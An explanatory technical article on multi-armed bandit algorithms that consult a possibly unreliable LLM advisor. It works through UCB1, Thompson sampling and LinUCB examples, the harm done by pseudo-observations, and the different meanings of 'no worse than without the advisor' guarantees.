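# Bandit algorithms that consult an unreliable AI advisor: when can they be guaranteed to do no worse than without it?

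## What does a bandit algorithm learn, and how can an advisor help or harm it?

In each round, a bandit algorithm picks one of several options, receives a reward, and uses the result to adjust its later picks. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine, because the algorithm's problem resembles that of a gambler choosing among machines that look alike but pay differently. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), Thompson introduced the problem in 1933 with clinical trials in mind, and Robbins later gave it its modern form. Websites now use bandit algorithms to choose headlines and advertisements, and shops use them to set prices.

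A bandit algorithm starts with no information about which options are good, so it chooses badly for a while as it learns. An advisor here is any source of suggestions of unknown quality, usually a large language model (LLM). Because an LLM has been trained on a great deal of text about products, people and machines, it may be able to identify good options from the start. Its suggestions could spare the algorithm some early losses. They could also cause new losses if they are wrong and the algorithm is slow to detect this or never does.

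### Arms, rewards and regret

The options are called arms, and the horizon, T, is the number of rounds that count towards the score. In the basic model in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), each arm has its own fixed distribution of rewards between 0 and 1, and each pull draws independently from it. The algorithm sees only the reward of the arm it pulled.

Suppose a learner has two arms, A with an average reward of 0.9 and B with an average reward of 0.5. They could be two ways of answering a customer's question, where the reward is 1 if the customer is satisfied and 0 if not. A then satisfies 90% of customers and B satisfies 50%. The learner is not given these figures.

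The usual score is regret, the expected reward lost over T rounds compared with always choosing the best arm. It equals each arm's shortfall against the best arm times the number of times the learner pulled it, summed over all arms (*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). In the example, B's shortfall is 0.4, so a learner that pulls B 50 times in 1,000 rounds has a regret of 20.

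In a contextual bandit, the learner sees some features of each case before choosing an arm. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, give the example of a teenage boy, who is more likely to read about iPods than about retirement plans. No single arm is best for everyone, so the learner needs a rule that maps features to arms. Regret measures how far the rule falls short of choosing the best arm for each case.

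### A UCB algorithm, round by round

The obvious strategy, pulling each arm once and then always choosing the one with the higher average so far, fails because it can get stuck on the worse arm. In the example, the first pull of A returns 0 with probability 0.1, and the first pull of B returns 1 with probability 0.5. Both happen one time in twenty. A's average is then 0 and B's always stays above 0, so the learner pulls B forever and loses 0.4 a round on average. Degenne, Garcelon and Perchet (2018), in *Bandits with Side Observations*, state the general result that this rule, called "follow the leader", has regret that grows in proportion to T.

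UCB algorithms repair the fault by ranking arms on their upper confidence bound (UCB), the highest mean reward that is still plausible given the data. The best-known one is UCB1, from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. It pulls every arm once. After that, it computes for each arm an index,

observed mean + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of rounds played so far and n the number of times it has pulled that arm, and it pulls the arm with the larger index. The square root is a margin of error. It shrinks as the learner pulls the arm and creeps up while the learner ignores it. Twice this margin is the confidence width, the distance between the highest and the lowest plausible mean.

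To keep the arithmetic clean, suppose every pull returns exactly the arm's average. After one pull of each arm, the run goes like this:

| Round | Pulls of A so far | Index of A | Pulls of B so far | Index of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 + 1.18 = 2.08 | 1 | 0.5 + 1.18 = 1.68 | A |
| 4 | 2 | 0.9 + 1.05 = 1.95 | 1 | 0.5 + 1.48 = 1.98 | B |
| 5 | 2 | 0.9 + 1.18 = 2.08 | 2 | 0.5 + 1.18 = 1.68 | A |
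| 6 | 3 | 0.9 + 1.04 = 1.94 | 2 | 0.5 + 1.27 = 1.77 | A |
| 7 | 4 | 0.9 + 0.95 = 1.85 | 2 | 0.5 + 1.34 = 1.84 | A |
| 8 | 5 | 0.9 + 0.88 = 1.78 | 2 | 0.5 + 1.39 = 1.89 | B |

The indices exceed 1, the highest possible mean, because the estimates are still very uncertain after so few pulls. In rounds 4 and 8 the algorithm returns to B, despite its lower average, because B's margin has grown enough to make up the difference. These returns add regret, but they keep the algorithm from getting stuck on the worse option. They also become less frequent. In this idealised run, B gets about 18 of the first 100 pulls and about 51 of the first 1,000, for a regret of roughly 20.

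Auer and colleagues proved that, with two arms whose means differ by Δ, the expected regret of UCB1 after T rounds is at most 8 ln T / Δ + (1 + π²/3) Δ. With Δ = 0.4 and T = 1,000, this is about 140. The bound is loose here because it has to hold for every pair of reward distributions with that difference. Below about 290 rounds, it exceeds 0.4 × T, the regret of pulling B every time, so it gives no useful guarantee at the beginning, when an advisor would be most useful.

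Some algorithms improve on UCB1, but there is a limit. Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that if an algorithm performs decently on all problems, its regret must grow at least like the logarithm of T. For rewards of 0 or 1 with means 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B, their formula gives a minimum of about 2 ln T pulls of B when T is large, or about 14 pulls at T = 1,000. An algorithm that always chose A would avoid these pulls, but it would do terribly on any problem where B was the better arm.

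### Two other learners: Thompson sampling and LinUCB

Thompson sampling explores by random draws instead of by a margin of error. It keeps a probability distribution over each arm's mean reward, and in each round it draws one value from every distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) explains that when rewards are 0 or 1, two counts are enough to describe each arm's distribution. One count goes up by 1 with each success and the other with each failure, and both usually start at 1. If arm A has had three successes and one failure, and arm B one of each, B still has the higher draw 29% of the time. The learner therefore keeps trying B, but less and less often as the counts build up. The starting counts are the prior, meaning what the learner believes before it has any data, and they are a natural place to put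 advice.

LinUCB, from Li and colleagues, is a UCB algorithm for the contextual case. It assumes that an arm's expected reward is a weighted sum of the features, and estimates each arm's weights by ridge regression, a form of least squares that pulls the weights towards zero while data are few. The index is the predicted reward plus a margin, α√(xᵀM⁻¹x), where x is the list of features, α sets how much to explore, and M is a matrix that starts as the identity and gains the term xxᵀ whenever the learner pulls the arm. The margin is wide when the features are unlike those seen on the arm's earlier pulls. If the only feature is the constant 1, the margin after n pulls is α/√(1 + n), which shrinks with n much as the margin in UCB1 does. On more than 33 million events from Yahoo's front page, LinUCB drew 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored the features, and its lead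 widened when data were scarcer.

### The cold start

All three algorithms start with no data about the arms, so they incur more regret per round early on. In the idealised UCB1 run, about a third of the regret comes from the first 100 of the 1,000 rounds. This cold-start problem recurs whenever a new user or article arrives without a history. It gets worse with more arms because the learner has to try each one.

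Outside knowledge shortens the learning period. Russo and colleagues simulated a three-armed problem in which the true success rates were mostly around 1% or 2%, as with banner advertisements. Thompson sampling had less regret when it started from a suitably low range of success rates than when it started with all rates equally likely, so that a 90% click rate was as likely as a 1% one. The designers of a system often don't know the typical rates. An LLM may supply them, because people have written so much about what other people click on, buy and prefer.

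*Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, October 2026) estimates how much this knowledge helps on real data. The researchers asked the model Qwen3-32B questions such as how much a given traveller would pay to save an hour, and turned the answers into a starting belief about that traveller's choices. On seven datasets, this belief predicted first choices 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than an uninformed start. Measured by log-loss, which penalises confident errors, it helped as much as surveying roughly 6 to 40 people. The advantage was short-lived, however, and on three of the datasets a single observed choice was enough to close the gap in accuracy. When the researchers asked the model for plausible ranges, the ranges were far too narrow, and they had to widen them about 16-fold before the learner could learn from them as quickly as from a simple fixed spread.

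Results from actual bandits are consistent with this. In *ParetoBandit* (2026), a system that routes requests among language models, informative starting beliefs removed between 9% and 37% of the total regret of an uninformed start, much of it early on. In the weakest setting, however, the confidence interval included zero. The gains depend on the beliefs being at least roughly right. *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (2026) also found that a badly framed prompt raised regret above that of the baseline, the same kind of algorithm run without advice, even where the LLM had relevant knowledge.

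### The forms advice takes

An advisor can tell the learner several kinds of thing, and each enters the algorithm at a different point.

- It can name an arm: "start with A". *What Should an LLM Know?* (2026) studies this for tuning software, where the arms are configurations and testing one is costly. A single call to the LLM picks promising configurations, and a fast conventional optimiser takes over. Such one-shot suggestions are often unreliable when the settings interact in complicated ways.
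- It can predict a reward: "A will satisfy 85% of customers, B about 60%". The learner can use the numbers as starting estimates. *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (2026) describes a live system that turns signals in the text of a new comment into starting counts for Thompson sampling.
- It can produce synthetic data, such as the preferences of imaginary users, on which Alamdari, Cao and Wilson (2024), in *Jump Starting Bandits with LLM-Generated Prior Knowledge*, train the learner before it meets real ones.
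- It can say which arms resemble each other. Chen, Lv and Xie (2026), in *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits*, cite work in which an LLM groups arms by meaning, so that the learner faces fewer distinct choices. If the LLM wrongly files A with some poor arm C, then failures of C count against A.

Designs also differ in when they consult the advisor. A warm start uses the advice once, before the first round. Other designs consult the advisor during the run, some only when the learner is unsure. Calling a large model at every step is slow and expensive, which is one practical argument for the warm start.

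### The evidence that never arrives

Bad advice can do more than minor harm to a bandit algorithm. It influences which actions the algorithm tries, and the algorithm sees rewards only for those actions, so experience often does not correct the advice.

A learner can detect an advisor's overestimate of a bad arm more easily than its underestimate of a good one. Suppose the advisor overestimates B's mean reward as 0.95. The learner tries B, sees rewards averaging 0.5, and discovers the error within a few dozen rounds. Now suppose the advisor underestimates A's mean reward as 0.3. The learner stays with B, whose rewards match what it expected, and gets no data on A that could reveal the error.

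UCB1 has some built-in protection, since A's margin keeps growing while the learner doesn't pull it. But the margin grows very slowly, because ln t doubles between round 10 and round 100, and doubles again only by round 10,000. The protection also depends on how the learner records the advice. If it records the advisor's claim about A as though it had pulled A many times, n is large and the margin small, so the learner takes a long time to return to A. If it removes A from its list of options, it never tries A again.

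This difficulty disappears under full feedback, where the learner sees every arm's reward whichever arm it chose. Slivkins's example is an investor who buys one stock in the morning and can read the prices of all the others in the evening. Even plain follow-the-leader then works. In the example of A and B, a standard inequality shows that the probability that B still has the higher average after t rounds falls at least as fast as e^(−0.08t), so total regret stays within about 5 however long the horizon. If an advisor had wrongly disparaged A, the learner would discover the error from A's rewards. The survey datasets of Arcanjo and colleagues are closer to this situation than to a bandit. The learner saw a user's choices one by one, whatever the LLM had predicted, so it would still see the correcting evidence even if it started with a poor belief.

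A learner can get most of this benefit without full feedback. Degenne and colleagues studied a learner that occasionally observes, for free, the reward of an arm it did not pull. If these observations keep coming at a steady rate, however low, regret can stay below a fixed limit forever. The important difference between such an observation and an LLM's prediction about A is that A did not produce the prediction.

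Suppose the learner follows an advisor who names one arm for the whole run. Over 1,000 rounds, its regret is zero if the advisor names A and 400 if the advisor names B, compared with about 20 for UCB1 without advice. By this rough calculation, following the advisor beats UCB1 on average only if the advisor is right more than about 95% of the time. The threshold is about 82% over 100 rounds and more than 99% over 10,000, because the regret from a wrong tip grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while UCB1's regret grows only logarithmically.

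## What exactly does "no worse than without the advisor" promise?

A designer who adds an LLM to a bandit algorithm wants some assurance against wrong advice, and that assurance is usually worded as "no worse than without the advisor". Researchers use such wording for at least five different guarantees, some of which allow a loss many times larger than the baseline's.

Let R be the advised learner's regret after T rounds, and R₀ the baseline's regret on the same problem. Let F be a worst-case bound that the baseline's regret stays below on every problem with K arms. For UCB algorithms, F is of order √(KT ln T). With two arms, 10,000 rounds and a leading constant of 1, F is about 430.

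In the example of A and B, UCB1 loses much less. It rarely pulls B once B's margin, √(2 ln T / n), has shrunk to the 0.4 gap between the arms. This takes n = 2 ln T / 0.4² pulls of B, or about 115, for a total loss of about 46.

| Reading | As an inequality | Largest regret it permits in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Same rate | R ≤ C × F on every problem, for some constant C that nobody states | 430 times an unknown number |
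| 2. Stated factor | R ≤ c × F on every problem, for a stated c, such as 2 | about 860 |
| 3. Stated extra cost | R ≤ R₀ + E, for a stated E, such as 20 | about 66 |
| 4. Every problem | R ≤ R₀ on every problem, whatever the advice | about 46 |
| 5. Every moment | reward so far ≥ baseline's reward so far, in every round of every run | never behind, even after round 1 |

The list runs from weakest to strongest, although a stated extra cost is only better than a stated factor if the cost is small.

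An advised learner that loses 400 in the example satisfies the same-rate reading, because 400 is below 430, even though it loses nearly nine times as much as the baseline. A rate also leaves C unspecified. If C were 10, the bound would be about 4,300, which would allow even a learner that pulls B in all 10,000 rounds and loses 4,000.

### Why a matching rate says so little

A worst-case bound has to cover the problem on which the baseline does worst, and the baseline does much better than that on A and B. *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (Han, Khamaru and Zhang, 2024) derives an equation for how often UCB pulls each arm on a given problem over a given horizon. For A and B over 10,000 rounds, the equation gives about 94 pulls of B and a regret of 38. The rough figure of 46 is a little higher because it ignores A's margin.

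The same equation shows how regret depends on the difference between the arms. If they differ by only 0.001, the learner pulls each about half the time, but each mistake loses so little that total regret is only about 5. Regret is highest, at about 97, when the arms differ by about 0.057. So a bound of 430 is more than four times the regret on even the worst two-armed problem, and eleven times the regret for A and B.

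The discrepancy grows with the horizon T. Regret on a fixed problem grows like ln T, while the worst-case bound grows roughly like √T, because the difference between arms that causes the most regret shrinks as T increases. Over a million rounds, UCB1 would lose about 69 on A and B, and F would be about 5,300.

*LIBRA* (Cao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves a regret rate but describes it as a stronger guarantee. Its system recommends medical treatments together with lifestyle changes, and consults an LLM whenever the learner's confidence width exceeds a threshold. The abstract says the system never performs worse than a pure bandit algorithm, even with an unreliable LLM. The introduction infers this from the two algorithms having the same sublinear regret bound. The every-problem reading doesn't follow from the same-rate reading, because two learners can share an upper bound while one loses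 far more than the other.

What Cao and colleagues prove is closer to a stated factor. If w is the threshold and η the advisor gap, regret is at most

max{1, η/w} × min{wT, F},

where F is now the bound for their own bandit algorithm without the LLM. An advisor that always names B has η = 0.4. If the designer sets w to 0.4 or more, the factor is 1. If the designer sets w to 0.1, the factor is 4, and an F of 430 becomes a guarantee of 1,720. The promise therefore depends on a threshold at least as large as the advisor gap, which the designer usually doesn't know. The discussion after the theorem mentions this condition, but the abstract omits it.

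### What a factor and an extra cost look like

Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, give a quantitative guarantee. Their learner starts with a log of past rewards, which serves as the advice. Before each round, it calculates how much reward it can risk while staying close to the log's level of reward. If that is enough to explore, it pulls the arm with the highest UCB. Otherwise it pulls the arm with the highest lower confidence bound (LCB), the lowest mean that is still plausible. This choice favours arms that the log covers well.

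For two arms whose means differ by Δ, with m logged rewards from the worse arm, their bounds on regret are

- for UCB with the same log: Δ(2L/Δ² − m) + Δ
- for the switching learner: Δ(4L/Δ² − m) + 24L/(αβ) + 2

as long as the brackets are positive. Here L is ln(2/δ), with δ a small probability that sets how cautious the confidence bounds are. β measures how uncertain the log leaves the average reward of the policy behind it, and α is a setting that makes the learner explore more freely as it rises. The switching learner has both a factor, since the 2 in front of L has become a 4, and an extra cost, the term with αβ.

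If A and B have 50 logged rewards each, T = 10,000, α = 1 and δ = 1/T², the regret bound is about 76 for UCB and about 700 for the switching learner, including about 525 from the extra term for switching. Sentenac and colleagues describe their algorithm as "marginally no worse" than the better of UCB and LCB, which is fair for growth rates but hard to reconcile with these figures. These are upper bounds, so the real difference may be much smaller. Still, a designer can use the formula to calculate the most regret that switching could add, which isn't possible from a growth rate alone.

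### Averages and single runs

The every-problem reading is probably what most people take the phrase to mean. It compares the regrets themselves, so a loose bound can't hide a loss. But regret is an average over runs, and an average of 46 could come from a learner that loses about 6 in each of 99 runs out of 100 and 4,000 in the remaining one. UCB behaves somewhat like this. Han and colleagues point out that its pull counts are heavy-tailed even when the noise in the rewards is not, so rare runs with very many pulls of a bad arm raise the average. This may matter much more to a clinic that runs one bandit than to a company that runs thousands of separate ones.

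The every-moment reading is too strict, although it would protect the single run. Suppose both learners face the same draws, and the first time their choices differ, the advised learner pulls A and the baseline pulls B. With rewards of 0 or 1, there is a 5% chance that A fails in that round and B succeeds. The advised learner is then behind, even though it chose the better arm. Only a learner that ignores the advisor and copies the baseline in every round can guarantee that it never falls behind.

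### No worse than what?

All five readings compare the advised learner with the baseline, which learns as it goes. Some guarantees that sound similar use a different comparator.

The baseline can instead be a fixed reference policy, such as whatever rule an organisation followed before. A mediocre reference is easy to match over a long horizon. Suppose the log contains four pulls of B for each pull of A, so the average logged reward is 0.58. A learner that always pulls B earns only 0.08 less per round than the reference, although it earns 0.4 less than the best arm. UCB1, whose regret is 46, earns about 3,150 more reward than the reference over 10,000 rounds.

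Matching the reference can be hard over a short horizon. If the log contains only pulls of A, UCB tries B first because it has no data on B, and it immediately falls behind the reference. Sentenac and colleagues found that LCB has the better guarantee against both the reference and the best arm when the horizon is much shorter than the log and the log covers the arms unevenly. UCB has the better guarantee against both when the horizon is much longer than the log, or when the log covers all arms evenly.

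Chandak, Kitamura and Tan (2026), in *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits*, extended this to arms described by features, under the same assumption about average rewards as LinUCB. Their algorithm, LinOtO, has two guarantees. Against the best arm, its regret bound is that of LinUCB plus a term that hardly grows with the number of rounds, which makes it a case of the stated extra cost, although the bounds leave out constants and logarithms. Against the reference, it may lose up to

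2(α + 2) √(dβ/m)

in every round, where d is the number of features, m the size of the log and β a confidence term that itself grows with d. This allowance shrinks as the log grows but stays the same however long the learner runs. It is also generous. With 20 features and a small α, the log needs roughly 100,000 entries before the allowance falls below 1 a round, which is the most that any learner can lose when average rewards lie between 0 and 1.

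LinOtO did much better than that in simulations with 20 features and only 100 logged rewards, all from suboptimal arms. In runs of 1,000 rounds it stayed close to the cautious LCB learner, and in runs of 8,000 rounds its regret levelled off much as LinUCB's did. When the log included the best arm, the LCB learner had almost no regret, while LinOtO incurred some from unnecessary exploration. A higher α setting improves the bound against the best arm but weakens the one against the reference.

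The comparator can also be the advisor itself. Cutkosky, Dann and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Initial Hints for Free in Stochastic Linear Bandits*, call the shortfall against a learner that always takes the suggested action "hint-based regret". It obeys a simple identity:

regret = T × (the hint's loss per round) + hint-based regret.

If the hint is A, its loss per round is 0, and UCB1's hint-based regret over 10,000 rounds is 46. If the hint is B, its loss per round is 0.4, and UCB1's hint-based regret is 46 − 4,000, or −3,954. So "no worse than the advisor" is a demanding standard when the advice is good and a very weak one when it is bad. By contrast, "no worse than the baseline" is easy to achieve with good advice and harder with bad advice. A guarantee relative to the advisor does not protect against bad advice, because a learner that follows every suggestion meets it perfectly.

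Cutkosky and colleagues bound both at once in a setting where the actions are all the points of a d-dimensional ball. Up to constants and logarithms, their regret is at most the smaller of T × (the hint's loss per round) + √T and d√T. The second term, d√T, is the best possible worst-case rate without a hint, so "for free" in their title means that the worst-case rate stays the same up to constants and logarithms. Lattimore had shown in 2015 that even this guarantee is impossible with ordinary separate arms.

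### Consistency, robustness and smoothness

Computer scientists who study algorithms with predictions have their own vocabulary for these promises, and papers on advised bandits borrow it. Their algorithms make decisions before the future is known, with the help of a forecast that may be wrong. Let ALG(x, y) be the algorithm's cost when the truth is x and the forecast is y, and OPT(x) the lowest cost possible with full knowledge of x. Benomar and Perchet (2025), in *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, define

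- consistency as the largest value of ALG(x, x) / OPT(x), where the forecast is exactly right
- robustness as the largest value of ALG(x, y) / OPT(x) over all truths and all forecasts, however wrong.

Smoothness covers the cases in between. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of smoothness in which the upper bound on the cost ratio rises with the forecast's error. For a bandit, consistency becomes the regret when the advice is right, and robustness becomes the regret when the advice is as harmful as possible.

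A robust algorithm can still do worse than it would without the forecast. The standard example is a skier who can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 100, and who doesn't know how long the season will last. Without a forecast, the best fixed plan is to rent for 99 days and then buy, which never costs more than about twice the optimum. Suppose the forecast is for a long season and the skier buys on day 50. If the forecast is right, the skier pays 149 instead of 100, or about 1.5 times the optimum. If the season ends that same day, the skier pays 149 instead of 50, or about 3 times the optimum.

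Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, show that no plan without randomness can avoid this trade-off. When the purchase price is high, such a plan that is (1 + λ)-consistent is at best (1 + 1/λ)-robust, for any λ between 0 and 1. A skier who wants a ratio of 1.1 when the forecast is right must accept a possible ratio of 11 when it is wrong. Both 3 and 11 count as robustness guarantees, but both are worse than the 2 the skier could guarantee by ignoring the forecast.

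### Why ratios do not translate into regret

These guarantees use the ratio of two totals, whereas regret is the difference between them. Always choosing A earns 9,000 in 10,000 rounds. An algorithm that stays within a ratio of 1.05 of this would be excellent by the standards of the skier's problem, yet it may lose about 430, more than nine times the baseline's loss. Any fixed ratio above 1 also permits a loss that grows in proportion to T, which bandit algorithms are designed to avoid. Ratios also depend on where zero is set, so adding 1 to every reward changes the ratio but not the regret. *Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning* (2026) therefore assumes that the costs of the actions are never negative when it studies the ratio.

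The two measures often differ in their comparator as well. In *A Tale of Two Metrics*, Andrew, Barman and colleagues (2015) studied problems in which the cost of each action changes from round to round and switching actions adds a further cost. In this setting, regret compares the algorithm with the best single action, while the competitive ratio compares it with the best sequence of actions, which can change between rounds. They proved that no algorithm can have both a constant competitive ratio and regret that grows more slowly than T. The conflict remains even if both comparisons use subtraction, so the difference in comparator is enough to cause it.

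In a bandit whose arms have fixed averages, the best single arm is also the best sequence, so this particular conflict disappears. But a theorem about ratios still does not apply to regret without a new proof. Zhao and colleagues similarly warn that an LLM's free text has no natural measure of error. Someone has to turn the text into a definite prediction and decide what counts as a mistake before any theorem on consistency or robustness can apply.

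### Brittle guarantees

An algorithm can have the best possible combination of consistency and robustness and still be of little use when the forecast is almost right. Benomar and Perchet call an algorithm brittle if an arbitrarily small error in the forecast can raise its ratio to the worst case.

They demonstrate this on a search problem. A target lies somewhere along a line, and the searcher, who starts at the origin, has a forecast of where it is. In the best plan without randomness, the searcher walks out in one direction, returns, walks further in the other direction, and so on, making each trip b times as long as the last. The searcher chooses the trip lengths so that one of the turning points is the forecast position. For b = 3, the searcher walks at most twice the distance to the target if the forecast is exact, and at most ten times that distance whatever the forecast.

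If the target is a step nearer than forecast, the searcher passes it on the way and the error does no harm. If it is a step farther, the searcher turns back just short of it, makes a full trip in the other direction, and finds it only on the next trip in the right direction. For a distant target, this raises the ratio from 2 to almost 10.

Benomar and Perchet repair this by stretching the forecast by a random amount, so that the searcher usually walks somewhat past the forecast position. With b = 3 and an average stretch of 50%, the guarantee for an exact forecast worsens from 2 to 2.5 on average, and the limit of 10 still holds. But if the forecast falls 1% short of the target, the expected ratio is now at most about 2.8. Randomising therefore reduces consistency but improves smoothness. They also report a 2024 proof by Angelopoulos and colleagues that in one-way trading, where a trader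 converts one currency into another as the rate changes, every algorithm with an optimal combination of consistency and robustness is brittle.

LLM advice will often be slightly wrong, so an advised bandit needs a guarantee that covers small errors. The bound of Cutkosky and colleagues does this by including the hint's loss per round multiplied by T, the number of rounds. A hint that loses 0.001 a round adds at most 10 to the bound over 10,000 rounds.

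## What happens when the AI's guesses are treated as real data?

The simplest warm start uses an LLM to simulate users' choices. The learner trains on these choices as if real people had made them, and the same learner is then used with real people. Each simulated choice is a pseudo-observation, which is a reward that the advisor predicted but the learner records as observed. The method has no safeguard against wrong predictions.

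### Training on imaginary users

Alamdari and colleagues introduced the method in 2024. Their program generates a user by sampling features such as age, income and past donations, then turns them into a short description. It prompts an LLM to choose between two options as that user, then repeats the prompt with the options reversed, because their order affects an LLM's answers. An option's simulated reward depends on how many of these comparisons it wins. When the researchers had the LLM score options from 0 to 100 instead, the scores were almost equal.

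LinUCB then trains on thousands of these users. When the real run starts, its estimates therefore reflect the LLM's guesses, and its confidence widths are as narrow as if it had trained on thousands of real observations.

In the first experiment, the arms were four styles of fundraising email. Warm starts from GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral Small cut regret over 1,000 rounds by 14% to 17%. But GPT-4o simulated the "real" donors, so the result mainly shows that some LLMs can predict another LLM's responses.

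The second experiment used real answers from a July 2020 survey, in which 1,970 Americans each chose five times between two hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines. Training on 10,000 simulated respondents cut regret over the first 1,000 rounds by 19% to 20%. With GPT-3.5 as the simulator, the reduction fell to 15% after 2,000 rounds and 8% after 9,855, when the survey data ran out. Alamdari and colleagues did not see a warm start do worse than a cold one, but they warned that it could if the simulated preferences differed enough from real ones.

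### A failure worked by hand

Suppose an LLM underestimates A, which really pays 0.9, and the designer enters its mean as 0.3 with 1,000 pseudo-observations. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the learner already knows that B pays 0.5. The UCB1 index of A is then

0.3 + √(2 ln t / 1,000).

It reaches 0.5 only when the square root reaches 0.2, which takes about 485 million rounds (ln t = 20). Until then the learner pulls B every time and loses 0.4 a round. A service with a million customers a day would take 16 months to try A once.

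With N pseudo-observations instead of 1,000, the wait is e^(0.02N) rounds, so doubling N squares the wait. The table also gives the average wait under Thompson sampling when A starts with 0.3N successes and 0.7N failures.

| Pseudo-observations of A, with mean 0.3 | Rounds until UCB1 first pulls A | Average rounds until Thompson sampling first pulls A |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | none | 11 |
| 100 | 7 | 43,000 |
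| 300 | 400 | 10¹² |
| 500 | 22,000 | 10¹⁹ |
| 1,000 | 485 million | more than 10³⁷ |

If every real pull of A returns exactly 0.9, this wait accounts for almost all of UCB1's regret, because the first pull raises A's average enough to keep its index above 0.5 and the learner stays with A from then on. The wait is longer if the learner also has to estimate B, because B's index then includes a margin too. With 300 pseudo-observations of A, the wait grows from about 400 rounds to about 8,600.

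The harm depends more on whether the advisor's error changes the ranking of the arms than on how large the error is. If the 1,000 pseudo-observations put A at 0.55, that estimate would still be far too low, but the learner would choose A from the start. Even if they put A at 0.45, just below B, the learner would try A by the fourth round.

*Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (2026) simulates this effect. The best arm yielded 0.6 and the second-best 0.5, and the learner started with 500 earlier observations of each arm and an allowance for their error. When the earlier data underestimated the best arm but the allowance was large enough to keep it ranked first, the learner did better than one without the data. When the allowance was too small for that, the learner pulled the second-best arm in almost every round.

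The damage was smaller when the earlier data came from a bandit algorithm that was choosing arms to earn reward. That algorithm had rarely pulled the arm that looked bad, so its data contained few misleading observations of that arm. LLM advice has no such limit, because an LLM can generate 10,000 simulated choices about an option it underrates as easily as about one it rates highly.

### The number of pseudo-observations as a setting

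The designer can choose how much weight the advice gets, and *ParetoBandit*, the system that routes requests among language models, has a setting for this. In a test on 1,824 prompts, its starting estimates came from logged scores of three models. Median regret was 78 without these estimates. With correct estimates weighted as 10, 100 and 1,000 pseudo-observations, it fell to 65, 62 and 56. When the scores of the best and worst models were swapped, median regret at the same weights was 78, 90 and 107.

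These losses are mild compared with those in the hand-worked example, probably for two reasons. The router gradually discounts old data, including the starting estimates, and its effective memory is about 333 requests. The swap also left the second-best model's score correct, so a router that wrongly avoided the best model could still choose one nearly as good (an average of 0.923 against 0.932).

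Some designs reduce the weight of pseudo-observations while the learner runs, as *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* proposes.

### Why Thompson sampling is more exposed

UCB1's margin for A grows while the learner ignores A, but Thompson sampling keeps drawing A's value from the same distribution until the learner pulls A again. With starting counts of 30 successes and 70 failures, a draw for A exceeds 0.5 about once in 43,000 rounds. After a first success, that rises only to about once in 25,000 rounds.

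This matters for systems like the one in *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation*, where text signals set the starting counts. Many of the comments have little or no feedback, so these counts strongly influence which ones people see.

*On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling* (Liu and Li, 2015) analyzes how regret depends on the prior when there are two arms and two candidate models of their rewards. If the prior gives probability p to the true model, worst-case regret over T rounds is of order √(T/p) when p is small and √((1 − p)T) when p is close to 1. Lowering p from 0.5 to 0.01 makes the first expression about seven times larger, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.99 makes the second about seven times smaller.

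They also proved matching lower bounds. In their hard case for a poor prior, the prior steers the learner towards an arm whose reward is 0.5 under both descriptions, so pulling it gives no information about which is true.

An example in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024) is more extreme. Safe arms give a reward of 0.5 and a risky arm gives 0.75, but the prior gives the risky arm only a 1/T² chance of being that good. The probability that Thompson sampling ever tries it in T rounds is then of order 1/T, so the learner almost always loses 0.25 a round for the whole run. This doesn't contradict the well-known guarantees for Thompson sampling because, as *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) points out, they assume a diffuse prior, under which every arm gets enough trials. The guarantees are therefore hard to combine with LLM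 advice, which is useful only if it makes the prior less diffuse.

*Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) gives a general bound for small errors. Suppose problems are drawn at random from a true prior, with all means between 0 and 1. Over T rounds, Thompson sampling with a wrong prior then earns at most 2T²ε less than with the true one. Here ε is the total-variation distance between the two priors, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event.

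For ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.2 over 10 rounds but 2,000 over 1,000 rounds, which is more than any learner could lose. The bound is therefore useful for short tasks, such as recommending a few articles to a visitor. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that the factor T² is unavoidable in the worst case.

### The prior error B₀

*Jump Start or False Start?* (Bayley, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the quality of a warm start for LinUCB to a single number. Cao and Wilson worked on both this paper and the original method.

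The idea is easiest to see with one arm and no features. Suppose the learner starts with N pseudo-observations whose average is m₀, while the arm's true mean is m. After n real pulls, and ignoring ridge regression's small pull towards zero, the error in its estimate is

(N(m₀ − m) + the sum of the random errors in the n real rewards) / (N + n).

LinUCB's margin for the arm is α/√(N + n). To see how large α must be, multiply the error by √(N + n). The part due to the advice becomes N(m₀ − m)/√(N + n), whose size is greatest before the first real pull, when it equals √N × |m₀ − m|. This is the prior error, B₀. If β is the usual allowance for randomness in the real rewards, then with high probability

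|estimate − truth| ≤ (β + B₀) / √(N + n).

With many features, the same argument gives

B₀ = √((θ₀ − θ*)ᵀ M₀ (θ₀ − θ*)),

where θ* is the list of true weights, θ₀ the weights fitted to the synthetic data, and M₀ LinUCB's matrix M at the end of the training. An error in a weight counts for more if the synthetic data contain many cases that bear on it.

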